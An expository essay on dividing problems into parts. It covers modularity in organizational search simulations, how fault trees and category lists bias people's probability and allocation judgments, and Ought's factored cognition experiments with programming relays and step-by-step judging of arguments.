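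Solvers rarely know the correct block size, so it matters whether blocks that are too large or too small do more harm. Dosi, Faillo and colleagues, in *Toward Formal Representations of Search Processes and Routines in Organizational Problem Solving*, survey simulations by Ethiraj and Levinthal that compare these errors. When firms improved their designs through small changes, blocks that were too large did less harm in the long run than blocks that were too small. When firms could only replace whole modules, small blocks did better, because replacing a large module is more likely to discard something that works. When firms could do both, large blocks were again the safer choice. In nearly decomposable problems, small blocks reduce quality less because the interactions they separate are weak.

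### Modules as options

Brusoni and colleagues present their work as a complement to Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's argument that division into modules creates options. A firm that develops a new version of a module can adopt it if it is better and keep the old one if it isn't. More modules give the firm more of these choices.

The option to choose among versions is worth more when it applies to each part of a product than when it applies only to the whole. Suppose a product has three parts, and each attempt to design a part is worth either 10 or 0 with equal probability. One attempt at each part gives a product worth 15 on average. A firm that makes two attempts at each part could build two complete products and sell the better one, which would be worth 19.7 on average. But if every version of a part works with every version of the others, the firm can choose the better version of each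 part separately, and the average rises to 22.5.

Brusoni and colleagues give the example of Rolls-Royce, whose three-shaft aircraft engine design was more modular than its competitors' two-shaft designs. By changing parts of one basic design, Rolls-Royce developed engines with between 42,000 and 115,000 pounds of thrust. Two of its competitors' engine families reached only 56,000 and 64,500 pounds, and their makers had to develop new families for larger aircraft.

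This advantage depends on somebody defining how the modules fit together before anyone works on them separately, which requires a precise understanding of the product. The calculation also assumes that the best version of one part doesn't depend on the version of another, which isn't true in the travel example.

### When conditions change

Baldwin and Clark also argue that modules are especially useful under uncertainty, because a firm can replace the affected module after an unexpected event. Brusoni and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They simulated searchers on a problem with 1,000 independent components, which is ideal for working on each component separately, but moved all the searchers to a new random configuration at every step. One group changed a single component at a time, and the other could change any number. From poor configurations, the searchers that could make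 large changes were more likely to find an improvement, and their improvements were larger.

Marengo and Dosi had found the same effect when they repeatedly changed the ranking of the configurations. The more often they changed it, the larger the blocks into which the surviving organizations divided the problem, even though the components did not interact. At the extreme, the only survivors were organizations that didn't divide the problem at all.

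The reason is easy to calculate in one of their test problems, which has 12 components and ranks configurations by their value as binary numbers. Switching any component from 0 to 1 is therefore an improvement. From the worst configuration, a single change gains 341 places on average, while a jump to a random configuration gains 2,048. Near the top, single changes work better. From second place, one in 12 leads to the best configuration, compared with one in 4,095 jumps. An organization that is often near the bottom therefore benefits from large changes.

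The disagreement with Baldwin and Clark may depend on how many things a firm can test at once. Searchers in these simulations try one new configuration per step, whatever the size of their blocks, while Baldwin and Clark have in mind firms that test many modules in parallel. If each of 1,000 teams could test its own component and see the effect immediately, they could repair the whole product in one step. Modules are therefore likely to help in a changing environment when firms can test them separately, and to hurt when each test requires the complete product.

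A further experiment by Brusoni and colleagues allowed for some of the benefits of modularity. Searchers had 20 steps to improve before a shock changed the value of half the components, and they knew which half to repair. Large changes still did better immediately after the shock. But each of the problem's 100 components interacted with 50 others, so a product like this would be hard to divide cleanly into modules.

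### Changes in how components fit together

Real firms can also get stuck because of how they divide their work. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) studied manufacturers of photolithographic alignment equipment, which lines up a circuit pattern with a silicon wafer before printing. They use *architectural innovation* to mean a change in how a product's components fit together, even if the components themselves stay much the same. The industry went through several such changes. They argue that established firms struggle with these changes because their knowledge of how components fit together is built into their structure and procedures. When this knowledge becomes outdated, the firms have trouble noticing and correcting it.

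The model explains part of this difficulty. A firm with a separate department for each component can keep improving the components but may be unable to reach a design that requires several of them to change together. However, a solver in the model would recognise the better design immediately on finding it, whereas Henderson and Clark's firms may fail to recognise what has changed, which is a problem of knowledge as well as search. Their study also covers only one industry, where established firms could have fallen behind for other reasons.

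Brusoni and colleagues describe a firm, Fujitsu, that coped better when a new type of reading head required a different architecture for hard disks. Like its competitors, Fujitsu relied on outside suppliers, but it had also continued to research materials, components and the system as a whole, including parts that it didn't produce. Brusoni and colleagues think this knowledge helped Fujitsu change its architecture successfully. On this view, a firm can divide production among suppliers without dividing its knowledge in the same way.

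### Research across disciplines

*The division of cognitive labor and the structure of interdisciplinary problems* (Reijula, Kuorikoski and MacLeod, 2023) uses the blocks to represent academic disciplines and the configurations to represent possible answers to a research problem. Universities usually decide which disciplines exist long before anyone encounters a particular problem, so the blocks may not fit it. For example, a study of how climate change affects ski tourism used one model of the climate, one of snowfall and two of the economy. The researchers built these models largely separately or used existing ones.

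Reijula and colleagues simulated problems with 12 components that formed two independent groups of six. Changing one component at a time again gave the best early results, but the results then stopped improving. They also tried every way of cutting the ordered list of 12 components into two blocks. The correct split, with six components in each block, did best, but a split into five and seven did almost as well. Researchers who used the slightly wrong split would have little reason to suspect a mistake, at least at first.

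The worst split put one component in one block and the remaining 11 in another. It did even worse than changing components one at a time or not dividing the problem at all. A likely reason is that it combines the disadvantages of both. The block of 11 has 2,048 settings, so searching it takes a long time, and the split still separates one component from the five it interacts with.

The order of work can matter too. In another example, two teams control two components each and start from 0000, which has a value of 0. The first team can reach 1000, worth 1, but then has to wait for the second team to move to 1010, worth 2. The first team can then move to 1110, worth 3, and the second can reach the best solution, 1111, worth 4. If each team finished its part in a single turn, they would stop at 1010. With this division, the teams can reach the best solution only if they return to their parts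 after seeing each other's results.

Reijula and colleagues suspect that research funding encourages researchers to divide problems too finely. Interdisciplinary projects typically last three to six years and consist of work packages with separate milestones. This structure rewards quick results from familiar methods. They suggest funding projects for longer, or evaluating them only after several disciplines have changed their parts. Delaying the evaluation has the same effect as merging the blocks, so the project can reach more solutions but needs more time. When a problem is urgent, a quick, imperfect answer may be preferable.

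These recommendations are hypotheses, because Reijula and colleagues simulated research projects and didn't measure real ones. The researchers intend the model mainly to show how such problems might arise.

### Starting again and redrawing the blocks

Solvers in these models have no memory of earlier attempts and cannot reason about why they are stuck. A real couple at 010 would know that a car is inconvenient in the centre because of parking, and might well ask whether it would be useful somewhere else. They could then think of the hotel on the coast without trying every combination. People who understand how parts interact can therefore find solutions that trial and error within fixed blocks would miss.

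Even without such understanding, a solver can start again from a different point. If the couple begin with a random plan and change random decisions one at a time, they reach the best plan with a probability of 5/16 (about 31 per cent). After ten independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is about 98 per cent. Restarting helps less with large problems that have many interactions. Kauffman found that as interactions increase, there are more local optima and the basin of attraction of the best configuration shrinks.

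Another option is to change the division. A couple stuck at 010 after deciding everything separately can escape by considering the car and the hotel together. Alternating between the other two pairings would not help, because 010 is a local optimum for both. In general, a solver who alternates between divisions gets stuck only at configurations that are local optima for all of them.

In simulations by Siggelkow and Levinthal, which Dosi, Faillo and colleagues also survey, many changes to a firm's structure improved its results even when the new structure was no better than the old one, because the change freed the firm from a configuration in which it had been stuck. Ethiraj and Levinthal tested whether managers could discover the correct structure by splitting and merging departments and moving tasks between them. The managers succeeded when one department influenced another but not the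 reverse, but they never arrived at a stable structure when departments influenced each other.

A solver can also begin with large blocks and make them smaller later. Marengo and Dosi show that once a search is close enough to a local optimum, smaller blocks can usually reach it faster, unless the last improvement requires changing every component of the largest block at once. They suggest that this could explain why new technologies often develop inside integrated firms, which later pass parts of the work to specialists. However, the specialists are then less likely to discover a different and better design.

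A mismatch between how an organization divides planning and how it divides work can be useful. Dosi, Levinthal and Marengo (2002), in *The Uneasy Organizational Matching Between Distribution of Knowledge, Division of Labor*, simulated organizations that used one division to set targets and another to carry them out. The problem had 15 components in three independent groups of five. When planners used the correct groups, organizations did best if workers changed one component at a time, because they met the targets quickly. When planners used blocks of three, which were too small, it helped to have workers change larger blocks. Workers then met the targets less accurately, and their deviations sometimes kept the organization from settling on a poor plan.

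The same researchers also found a case where components 4 and 5 belonged to more than one group, interacting with components 1 to 3 and also with components 6 to 8. Planning worked well with the blocks {1,2,3,4,5} and {6,7,8}, which kept the two shared components together. It worked less well with {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8}, which separated them.

All these models take the components as given. In practice, a specialist given a sub-task may discover choices within it that nobody had listed. Marengo and Dosi acknowledge that their model leaves out this advantage of dividing work. It also leaves out the opposite case, in which the best solution depends on a choice that nobody has included in any block.

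## How a division decides which factors are noticed and how much they count

People who work from a list of possible causes tend to overlook what the list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, with diagrams that engineers use to assess risks. A *fault tree* divides a failure into categories of possible causes, and the categories into more specific causes. One tree for a salt mine that stores radioactive waste has branches for a meteorite strike, volcanic activity and groundwater. The groundwater branch divides into causes such as accidental drilling and a badly sealed shaft. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out that such an analysis looks objective but depends on somebody's educated intuition about which branches to include.

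### A car that fails to start

The experiment used a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six categories of causes and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 delays each category causes. Two further groups saw a pruned tree with only three of the six categories, plus "all other problems". The instructions told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Slovic and colleagues give the average answers, shown here as percentages:

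| Category | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | Not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5 | Not shown | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | Not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | Not shown | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | Not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | Not shown | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

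In the first pruned tree, "all other problems" also covers the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. If students had kept these in mind, they should have given it 46.8 per cent, the sum of the four figures from the full tree, but they gave it 14.0 per cent. In the second pruned tree, it should have received 61.1 per cent but received 22.7 per cent.

The first group answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist. Deleting the three branches from the full tree and scaling up the other figures to total 100 gives the battery 43.2 per cent, the fuel system 31.6, other engine problems 12.4 and all other problems 12.8, all within two points of the students' answers. The second group did slightly better, giving "all other problems" more than the 16.7 per cent that the same calculation produces. Perhaps more of them noticed an omission because a flat battery is a familiar cause.

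A second study confirmed these results and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely.

The researchers then tested professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6.0 per cent. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree should have given it 44.1 per cent but gave it 21.5. The mechanics therefore moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16 per cent for students who saw the same tree, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in describing them as almost as insensitive to omissions as the students. The difference is uncertain with such small groups, but it is consistent with *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased,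 though they also failed to adjust fully.

### Why the missing causes disappear

There are at least three possible explanations, which Russo and Kolzow tested against each other in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). One is *availability*, the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind. People think of spark plugs and faulty coils when they read "ignition system", but of nothing in particular when they read "all other problems".

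Another explanation is that the categories are ambiguous. In the original tree, a defective ignition switch belongs to the starting system, but someone could reasonably count it under the ignition system. A person who thinks of a loose cable between the battery and the starter might count it under the starting system if the tree has that branch, and under the battery if it doesn't. Removing the branch would then raise the battery's share even though the person has forgotten nothing.

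The third explanation is that people trust the author of the tree. They may assume that an expert who lists only three categories has chosen the three that matter. If so, it is sensible for them to give everything else a low estimate.

Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity that the tree's designer could not remove made it worse. People had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the underestimation to credibility. This suggests that when someone divides a task, warning people that the list may be incomplete, as the students in 1978 were warned, will not help much.

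The person who writes the list also relies on memory, which may be a poor guide to what matters. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged accidents to cause about as many deaths as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two American newspapers had more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. People's estimates were closely related to newspaper coverage even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates. Slovic and colleagues caution that newspapers could be responding to what their readers already consider important, rather than influencing it. Either way, someone who lists dangers from memory would probably give accidents several branches and diseases too few.

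### Judging descriptions instead of events

*Support theory* offers a more general account of why a list affects people's estimates. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can have different probabilities. The theory calls these descriptions *hypotheses*. Each hypothesis *A* has some *support* *s*(*A*), which represents how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that *A* is true rather than an alternative *B* is *A*'s share of the total support:

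*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

The theory also assumes that *unpacking* a hypothesis, which means naming its parts, can increase its support. If *A* consists of two separate possibilities, *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, then

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*<sub>1</sub> or *A*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ *s*(*A*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*(*A*<sub>2</sub>)

The first term is the support for the general description, the second is the support for a description that names both parts, and the third is the sum of the support for each part when a person judges them separately. Naming the parts may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or make those possibilities seem more important.

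Suppose a driver thinks a car failed to start because of either an electrical fault or something else, and each hypothesis has a support of 4. The judged probability of an electrical fault is 4/8, or 50 per cent. A mechanic can change this judgement without telling the driver anything new about the car. If the mechanic describes electrical faults as "a flat battery, a corroded terminal, a faulty coil or some other electrical fault", their support might rise to 6 and the judged probability to 6/10, or 60 per cent. If the mechanic instead unpacks "something else" into an empty tank, a blocked fuel filter and so on, the support for "something else" might rise to 6, and the judged probability of an electrical fault would fall to 4/10, or 40 per cent.

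The theory also predicts when judged probabilities will fail to add up to 100 per cent. With only two hypotheses they always do add up, because both fractions have the same denominator. But suppose three possible causes each have a support of 3, and a person judges each cause against the other two combined. If the description "one of the other causes" has a support of only 4 instead of 6, each cause gets a probability of 3/7, or about 43 per cent, and the three add up to 129 per cent. Tversky and Koehler call such judgments *subadditive*, because the judged probability of the whole is less than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts. They report that experiments confirm both predictions. A manager who asks three specialists how likely their own part of a project is to cause a delay could therefore get answers that add up to more than 100 per cent, even if none of them is trying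 to exaggerate.

The effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities, but it still occurs. It appeared in the car experiment, which asked about frequencies (how many of every 100 delays).

One result from the car experiment fits the theory less well. According to Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977), a summary of research for the US Defense Department, splitting a branch in two made it seem more important, but adding detail to the tree or to some of its branches had relatively little effect. If naming specific causes increases support, adding detail to a branch should also have made it seem more important. The branch labels may already have reminded people of most of the causes beneath them. Or people may respond to the number of categories they have to estimate. Splitting a branch increases that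 number, but adding detail to it doesn't.

### A pull towards equal shares

When people know nothing about a set of possibilities, they often consider them equally likely. With ten unknown candidates for a prize, each seems to have a one-in-ten chance. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that this habit also biases people's answers towards equal probabilities when a decision analyst lists events and asks for the probability of each. They call this *partition dependence*, because the answers depend on how the analyst has divided up the possibilities. They suspect that people start from equal probabilities, the *ignorance prior*, and then adjust too little for what they know.

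A simple formula captures the idea. Let *b* be the probability that fits what a person knows about an event, *n* the number of events on the list and *w* the weight the person puts on knowledge instead of equal shares. The judged probability is then

*p* = *wb* + (1 − *w*)/*n*

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model that combines the support for an event with a prior belief.

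Suppose one of the travellers to Lisbon believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the first problem of the trip will involve the hotel. If *w* is 0.6, the traveller's answer depends on the list:

| List of possible first problems | Share of each item under equal shares | Judged probability of a hotel problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel; anything else | 50% | 26% |
| Hotel; flight; luggage; health; anything else | 20% | 14% |
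| Hotel reception; hotel room; flight; luggage; health; anything else | 16.7% | 19.3% |

With the first list, the answer is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 per cent. With the second, it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 per cent. The third list splits the hotel into two items. If the traveller considers them equally likely to cause the first problem, each gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 16.7, or about 9.7 per cent, and together they get 19.3 per cent. The traveller's belief is the same throughout, but the first list makes a hotel problem seem almost twice as likely as the second does.

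This pull towards equal shares cannot by itself explain the results from the pruned fault trees. With four categories, it would draw the estimate for "all other problems" towards 25 per cent. If students had remembered the missing branches of the first pruned tree and started from 46.8 per cent, they would have ended up between 25 and 46.8 per cent. They actually answered 14.0 per cent, below that range, so they must also have forgotten some of the missing causes. Allowing for the same pull in the answers to the full tree does not account for the difference.

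The wording of a question can suggest a different list of possibilities. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated experiments from 2003 by Fox and Rottenstreich, who had asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't) and the second suggests seven. In the original experiments, 49 per cent of answers to the second kind of question matched an equal share for the longer list (one in seven for the days of the week), compared with 19 per cent of answers to the first kind.

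In another of the original experiments, participants read part of a letter of recommendation and judged a candidate's chance of getting a job. Although the letter gave them some relevant information, their median answer was 40 per cent when the question suggested two possibilities and 23 per cent when it suggested a longer list. Fox and Rottenstreich also included a case in which the longer list implied a probability above one half. There, the average answer was 72 per cent with the list and 61 per cent without it, so mentioning more possibilities does not simply make people more cautious.

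Ding and Feldman tested 603 Americans online and confirmed most of these findings, but with weaker effects. They found no consistent support in one of the three questions in the first experiment, or in an experiment on decisions, in which participants chose between two options and some received a real reward. In the original version of the decision experiment, 23 per cent chose the riskier option when its wording suggested two possibilities and 11 per cent when it suggested more, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The effect on people's estimates is therefore better established than the effect on their choices.

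Asking for a range does not solve the problem either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same dependence when people give a lower and an upper probability, even though they could express their ignorance with a wide range instead of relying on equal shares.

### Dividing money and objectives

Categories also affect how people distribute things they value. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found partition dependence when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread enjoyable experiences over time and chose from a menu. A donor with €1,200 who gives equal amounts to "local charities" and "international charities" will give €600 locally. If the form instead lists a food bank, a library, a sports club and international charities, equal amounts would send €900 to local causes. Most donors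 presumably wouldn't split their money exactly equally, but a tendency to do so would still favour the side with more options on the form.

The effect was weaker for people who had more experience with the options or stronger preferences. Attempts to repeat one of the experiments, in which participants chose sweets from several bowls, have had mixed results. Ding and Feldman report that one team found no effect, while Feldman and another colleague did. They also describe a hiring study in which grouping applicants by gender, nationality or university led people to choose applicants who varied more in that attribute. The grouping also had this effect on experienced human resources professionals.

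If importance weights respond to categories in the same way, splitting an objective could change a decision. Suppose the couple rate two hotels from 0 to 10. The cheap one scores 8 for price and 5 for comfort, and the comfortable one scores 5 for price and 8 for comfort. Without the influence of a list, the couple would give price 60 per cent of the weight. With *w* at 0.6 again and only two objectives on the list, price gets 56 per cent and comfort 44, so the cheap hotel wins by 6.68 to 6.32.

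Now suppose the couple replace "comfort" with "quiet", "bed" and "breakfast", and each hotel keeps its comfort score on all three. Price gets 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 25 = 46 per cent of the weight, and the three parts of comfort share the other 54 per cent. The comfortable hotel now wins by 6.62 to 6.38, although neither the hotels nor the couple's preferences have changed. Someone who wants a particular result could exploit this by splitting the objectives that favour it, but someone who knows more about comfort than about prices might do the same by accident.

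### When a list brings new factors to mind

The same mechanism can make a division useful, because a list can bring up causes people would never have considered. The tree in the car experiment included a package on the front seat, which could slowly drain the battery of some 1974 models. Hardly anyone but a mechanic would think of this unprompted. People who saw the full tree also judged starting failures more likely than people who saw a pruned one did, as one would expect if the extra branches reminded them of more ways a car can fail.

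It is harder to tell whether this made their estimates better, because the comparison between full and pruned trees does not include a count of real starting failures. It shows only that people were inconsistent. A longer list could lead people to overestimate a risk, just as a shorter one leads them to underestimate it. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely danger can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. They give the example of genetic engineering researchers who publicly raised the remote possibility of contamination by newly created organisms. The researchers soon regretted it because the public debate came to treat these hypothetical dangers as real.

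An obvious precaution is to list everything that comes to mind before making an estimate. Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff tested this with people estimating the size of categories, in a study described in the report by Decisions and Designs. In one task, the examples people could recall predicted their estimates better than the true size of the category did, and listing those examples first improved the estimates. In another task, recall did not predict the estimates, and listing examples made no difference. The report warns that listing examples where it does not help could make people more confident without making them more accurate.

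People may also stop looking too early. Shaklee and Fischhoff, whose experiments appear in the same report, found that once people have a plausible explanation for an event, they tend to consider other possible causes unnecessary. The order in which they receive information can therefore affect which cause they think is most important. This is a particular risk when the parts of a problem are examined one after another. A mechanic who starts with the battery and finds it weak may never check the fuel system, even if the tank is also empty. Assigning each system to a different person would ensure that someone checks the fuel, although the person who combines the results could still dismiss everything after the first good explanation.

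### Causes that cross the categories

Even a long list can miss causes that do not belong to any one category. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The systems were supposed to be independent, but their electrical cables ran close together. Someone who examined the systems one by one could have found each of them satisfactory, because the danger came from the cables' shared location.

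The designers of the DC-10 airliner missed a different kind of connection. They had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems, and the aircraft failed on several early flights. Separating the cargo compartment from the controls makes sense if a different team builds each, but then neither team has an obvious reason to ask how a loss of pressure in the compartment would affect the controls. The late flight and the early-closing reception in Lisbon are connected in the same way.

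Slovic and colleagues also mention human behaviour, which is easy to leave out of a list of technical parts. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, inadequately trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misunderstood what was wrong with the reactor. Dams and levees can encourage people to build on flood plains because partial protection makes them feel safe. Floods become rarer, but each does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. An engineer asked only how much a dam reduces flooding could answer correctly but leave out the rise in losses, which matters most.

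Slovic and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate overconfidence among experts, so the cases do not show how often divisions cause such mistakes. Experts might have missed the same dangers if they had considered the whole system at once. But the cases show why adding more categories of the same kind is not always enough. Adding a sixth cooling system to the list would not have revealed the shared cables, but a second list arranged by location might have, because it would have put the cables for all five systems under the same heading.

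### Writing and checking the sub-questions

How a decomposer words a sub-question can matter as much as which sub-questions they choose. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which four groups estimated how deadly various conditions were, each from a differently worded question. For diabetes, the first group estimated deaths per 100,000 sufferers and gave an average of 487. The second group was told how many people had the disease and estimated how many of them died, which implied 101 deaths per 100,000. The third estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, which implied 52. The fourth was told how many had died and estimated how many had survived, which implied 5,666. The true figure was 800. A solver given only one of these questions could not know that another wording would have produced an answer up to a hundred times larger.

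Asking the same person to work with two different lists can show some of the division's influence. If the formula for equal shares holds, the person's belief can also be calculated from the two answers. The traveller put the probability of a hotel problem at 26 per cent with two items on the list and 14 per cent with five. The difference of 12 points must equal (1 − *w*) × (50 − 20), so 1 − *w* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.6. Substituting this into the first answer gives a belief of (26 − 0.4 × 50)/0.6, or 10 per cent. In practice, people may remember their first answer and try to be consistent, or the longer list may remind them of something new and change their belief. The calculation is therefore most useful as a warning that neither answer deserves much confidence when two reasonable lists lead to very different ones.

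Similar problems could arise when a language model writes a research report from a list of sub-questions. If it searches only for answers to those sub-questions, it will find a factor missing from the list only if one of its sources mentions it. The number of sub-questions can also affect emphasis. If a report on a new tram line has five sections of equal length and one is about cost, cost takes up 20 per cent of the report. If construction costs and running costs each get their own section instead, the share rises to 33 per cent, even if the model has no bias of its own. The experiments described here all involved people, so they don't show whether a model's estimates also move towards equal shares or rise when a prompt names more causes.

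They do suggest some caution about the usual safeguards. For example, EffGen's requirement that the sub-tasks cover the whole task helps only if the model can tell what is missing, which the students and mechanics found difficult even with an explicit category for everything else. A final sub-question such as "Are there any other considerations?" may have the same weakness as "all other problems". It would probably be more useful to have a second solver divide the task on a different principle, without seeing the first list, and then compare the two. For the tram line, one list might follow the stages of the project and the other the groups of people it affects. The second list is much more likely to include shopkeepers who lose customers while the street is closed.

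## Factored cognition experiments with people who see only one part

In factored cognition, each solver sees little beyond their own sub-question, so most participants cannot compare two lists of sub-questions. Ought spent several years studying whether people can solve hard problems this way.

The *factored cognition hypothesis* is that people can solve complex thinking tasks by recursively dividing them into easier, self-contained sub-tasks. "Self-contained" means that someone can solve the sub-task without knowing anything about the wider task. For example, someone working on part of a hard physics problem should be able to do their part without having seen the problem or even knowing that it is about physics. This is much stricter than most workplaces, where colleagues usually know what project they are working on. A worker who sees only one part also cannot judge the purpose of the whole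 task.

Ought wanted records of people reasoning in small, explicit steps that a model could learn to imitate as part of a training method called iterated amplification. Its introduction to the idea describes a thought experiment in which the reader has 15 minutes to answer a question, with up to 100 assistants. The assistants are copies of the reader who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If each assistant has another 100 assistants, this adds up to 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of thinking, more than a year of full-time work.

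The person at the top still has only 15 minutes. If they use all 100 assistants, they have nine seconds to write each question and read its answer. The hypothesis therefore depends on people finding questions whose answers are short and easy to combine.

### A question divided into a tree

Suppose the couple going to Lisbon want to know whether they can get into their hotel on the first night. Five solvers could answer the question like this:

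| Solver | Question | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can guests who land in Lisbon at 00:30 check in at Hotel X that night? | No, they would arrive more than two hours after reception closes |
| 2 | Until what time can guests check in at Hotel X? | 23:00 |
| 3 | When do passengers with hand luggage who land in Lisbon at 00:30 reach the address of Hotel X? | About 01:20 |
| 4 | How long do passengers with hand luggage need from landing in Lisbon to reaching the taxi rank? | 30 minutes |
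| 5 | How long does a taxi take at night from Lisbon airport to this address? | 20 minutes |

Solver 1 wrote the questions for solvers 2 and 3, and solver 3 wrote the questions for solvers 4 and 5. Each solver sees only their own question and the answers to any sub-questions they asked. The question "Will they get there in time?" would not be self-contained, because a solver who received it would not know who was travelling or what they had to be in time for.

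Even with well-written questions, the tree can miss a relevant fact. While looking up the closing time, solver 2 may read that guests who write in advance get a code for the front door. This would change the answer to the couple's question, but solver 2 knows only that somebody wants a time and has little reason to mention the code. Solver 2 would have mentioned it if asked "How can a guest who arrives at 01:20 get in?" But solver 1 could ask this only after hearing from solver 3, so solver 1 could not have sent questions to both solvers at the same time.

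Some questions, such as why a character in a novel crashed a car, concern material that is too long to pass around. Ought's software lets solvers pass on a reference to the novel instead, which others can open when they need it. In principle, a tree of this kind can carry out any procedure that a computer can, if the solvers make no mistakes. Ought's researchers concluded that if a tree cannot solve a problem, the difficulty must be in finding the right procedure through short, separate pieces of work.

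### Programming in ten-minute turns

Between September and November 2018, Ought tested a simpler arrangement, in which people worked on a problem one after another. The 103 volunteers were programmers, and the problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require some code. One of the simpler examples is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over.

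The players started 40 problems and worked on them for 48 hours in total, but solved only four. Ought estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players spent an average of 72 minutes on each, which is within that range. But the time was spread unevenly, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one problem. Their program recorded which digits had already appeared in a number, but one line failed to mark the first digit. This error remained until the last player and probably contributed to the failure. A programmer who had written the whole program might have remembered making that choice. Each relay player had only ten minutes and first had to understand a large problem and a lot of unfamiliar code, which left little time to find the mistake.

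One participant later recalled ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. They made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, someone had noted that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. So self-contained sub-tasks helped when players managed to write them, but writing one took part of a turn.

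Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on these problems than people working alone. It cautioned that it had not compared the two rigorously, and noted that players might improve as they learned to coordinate. The relay also differed from the tree Ought had in mind, because every player could see the whole problem and all earlier notes. So it is better evidence about handoffs under time pressure than about solvers who know only their own part.

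### Judging an argument one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a later experiment that gave people much less to look at. It tested whether people who had not read a film review could jointly decide whether a claim about it was true. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

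The judges saw only one step at a time. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated the probability that the subclaim was true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated the probability that the main claim was true if all the subclaims were. The full cases had about four steps on average, and at least four judges rated each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

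To decide whether a step passed, Ought chose a percentile of its ratings and compared it with a pass mark. If four judges gave ratings of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, for example, the 25th percentile would be 17.5 per cent. A low percentile gives more influence to the most sceptical judges. Ought also tested two simpler versions, one in which judges saw the claim alone and one in which they saw the claim with quotations but no subclaims. Altogether it collected 2,722 ratings. With the settings that Ought considered best for each version, the results were:

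| What judges rated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The steps of the full case | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the percentile and the pass mark for each version after seeing the data. It looked for settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true. In the first row, judges who saw only the claim gave a median rating of 50 per cent to both true and false claims, yet the best settings still produced 55 per cent correct decisions. If Ought had used the median rating and a pass mark of 75 per cent, it would have accepted only ten of the full cases, four of them for false claims. Ought also found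 no clear difference between the full cases and the claims with quotations.

Still, the judges did notice some bad steps. At the 25th percentile of the judges' ratings, nine of the false claims had a step rated below 25 per cent, compared with only one of the true claims. But judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. Even for false claims, the average rating was usually above 50 per cent.

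Ought examined in detail the mistakes made with the 25th percentile and a pass mark of 50 per cent. Nine false claims passed. One was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but meant immature people in their twenties. Someone who read the whole review would know this from scattered remarks, such as a mention that one activist had graduated from college. The second expert could not fit these remarks into a 200-character rebuttal.

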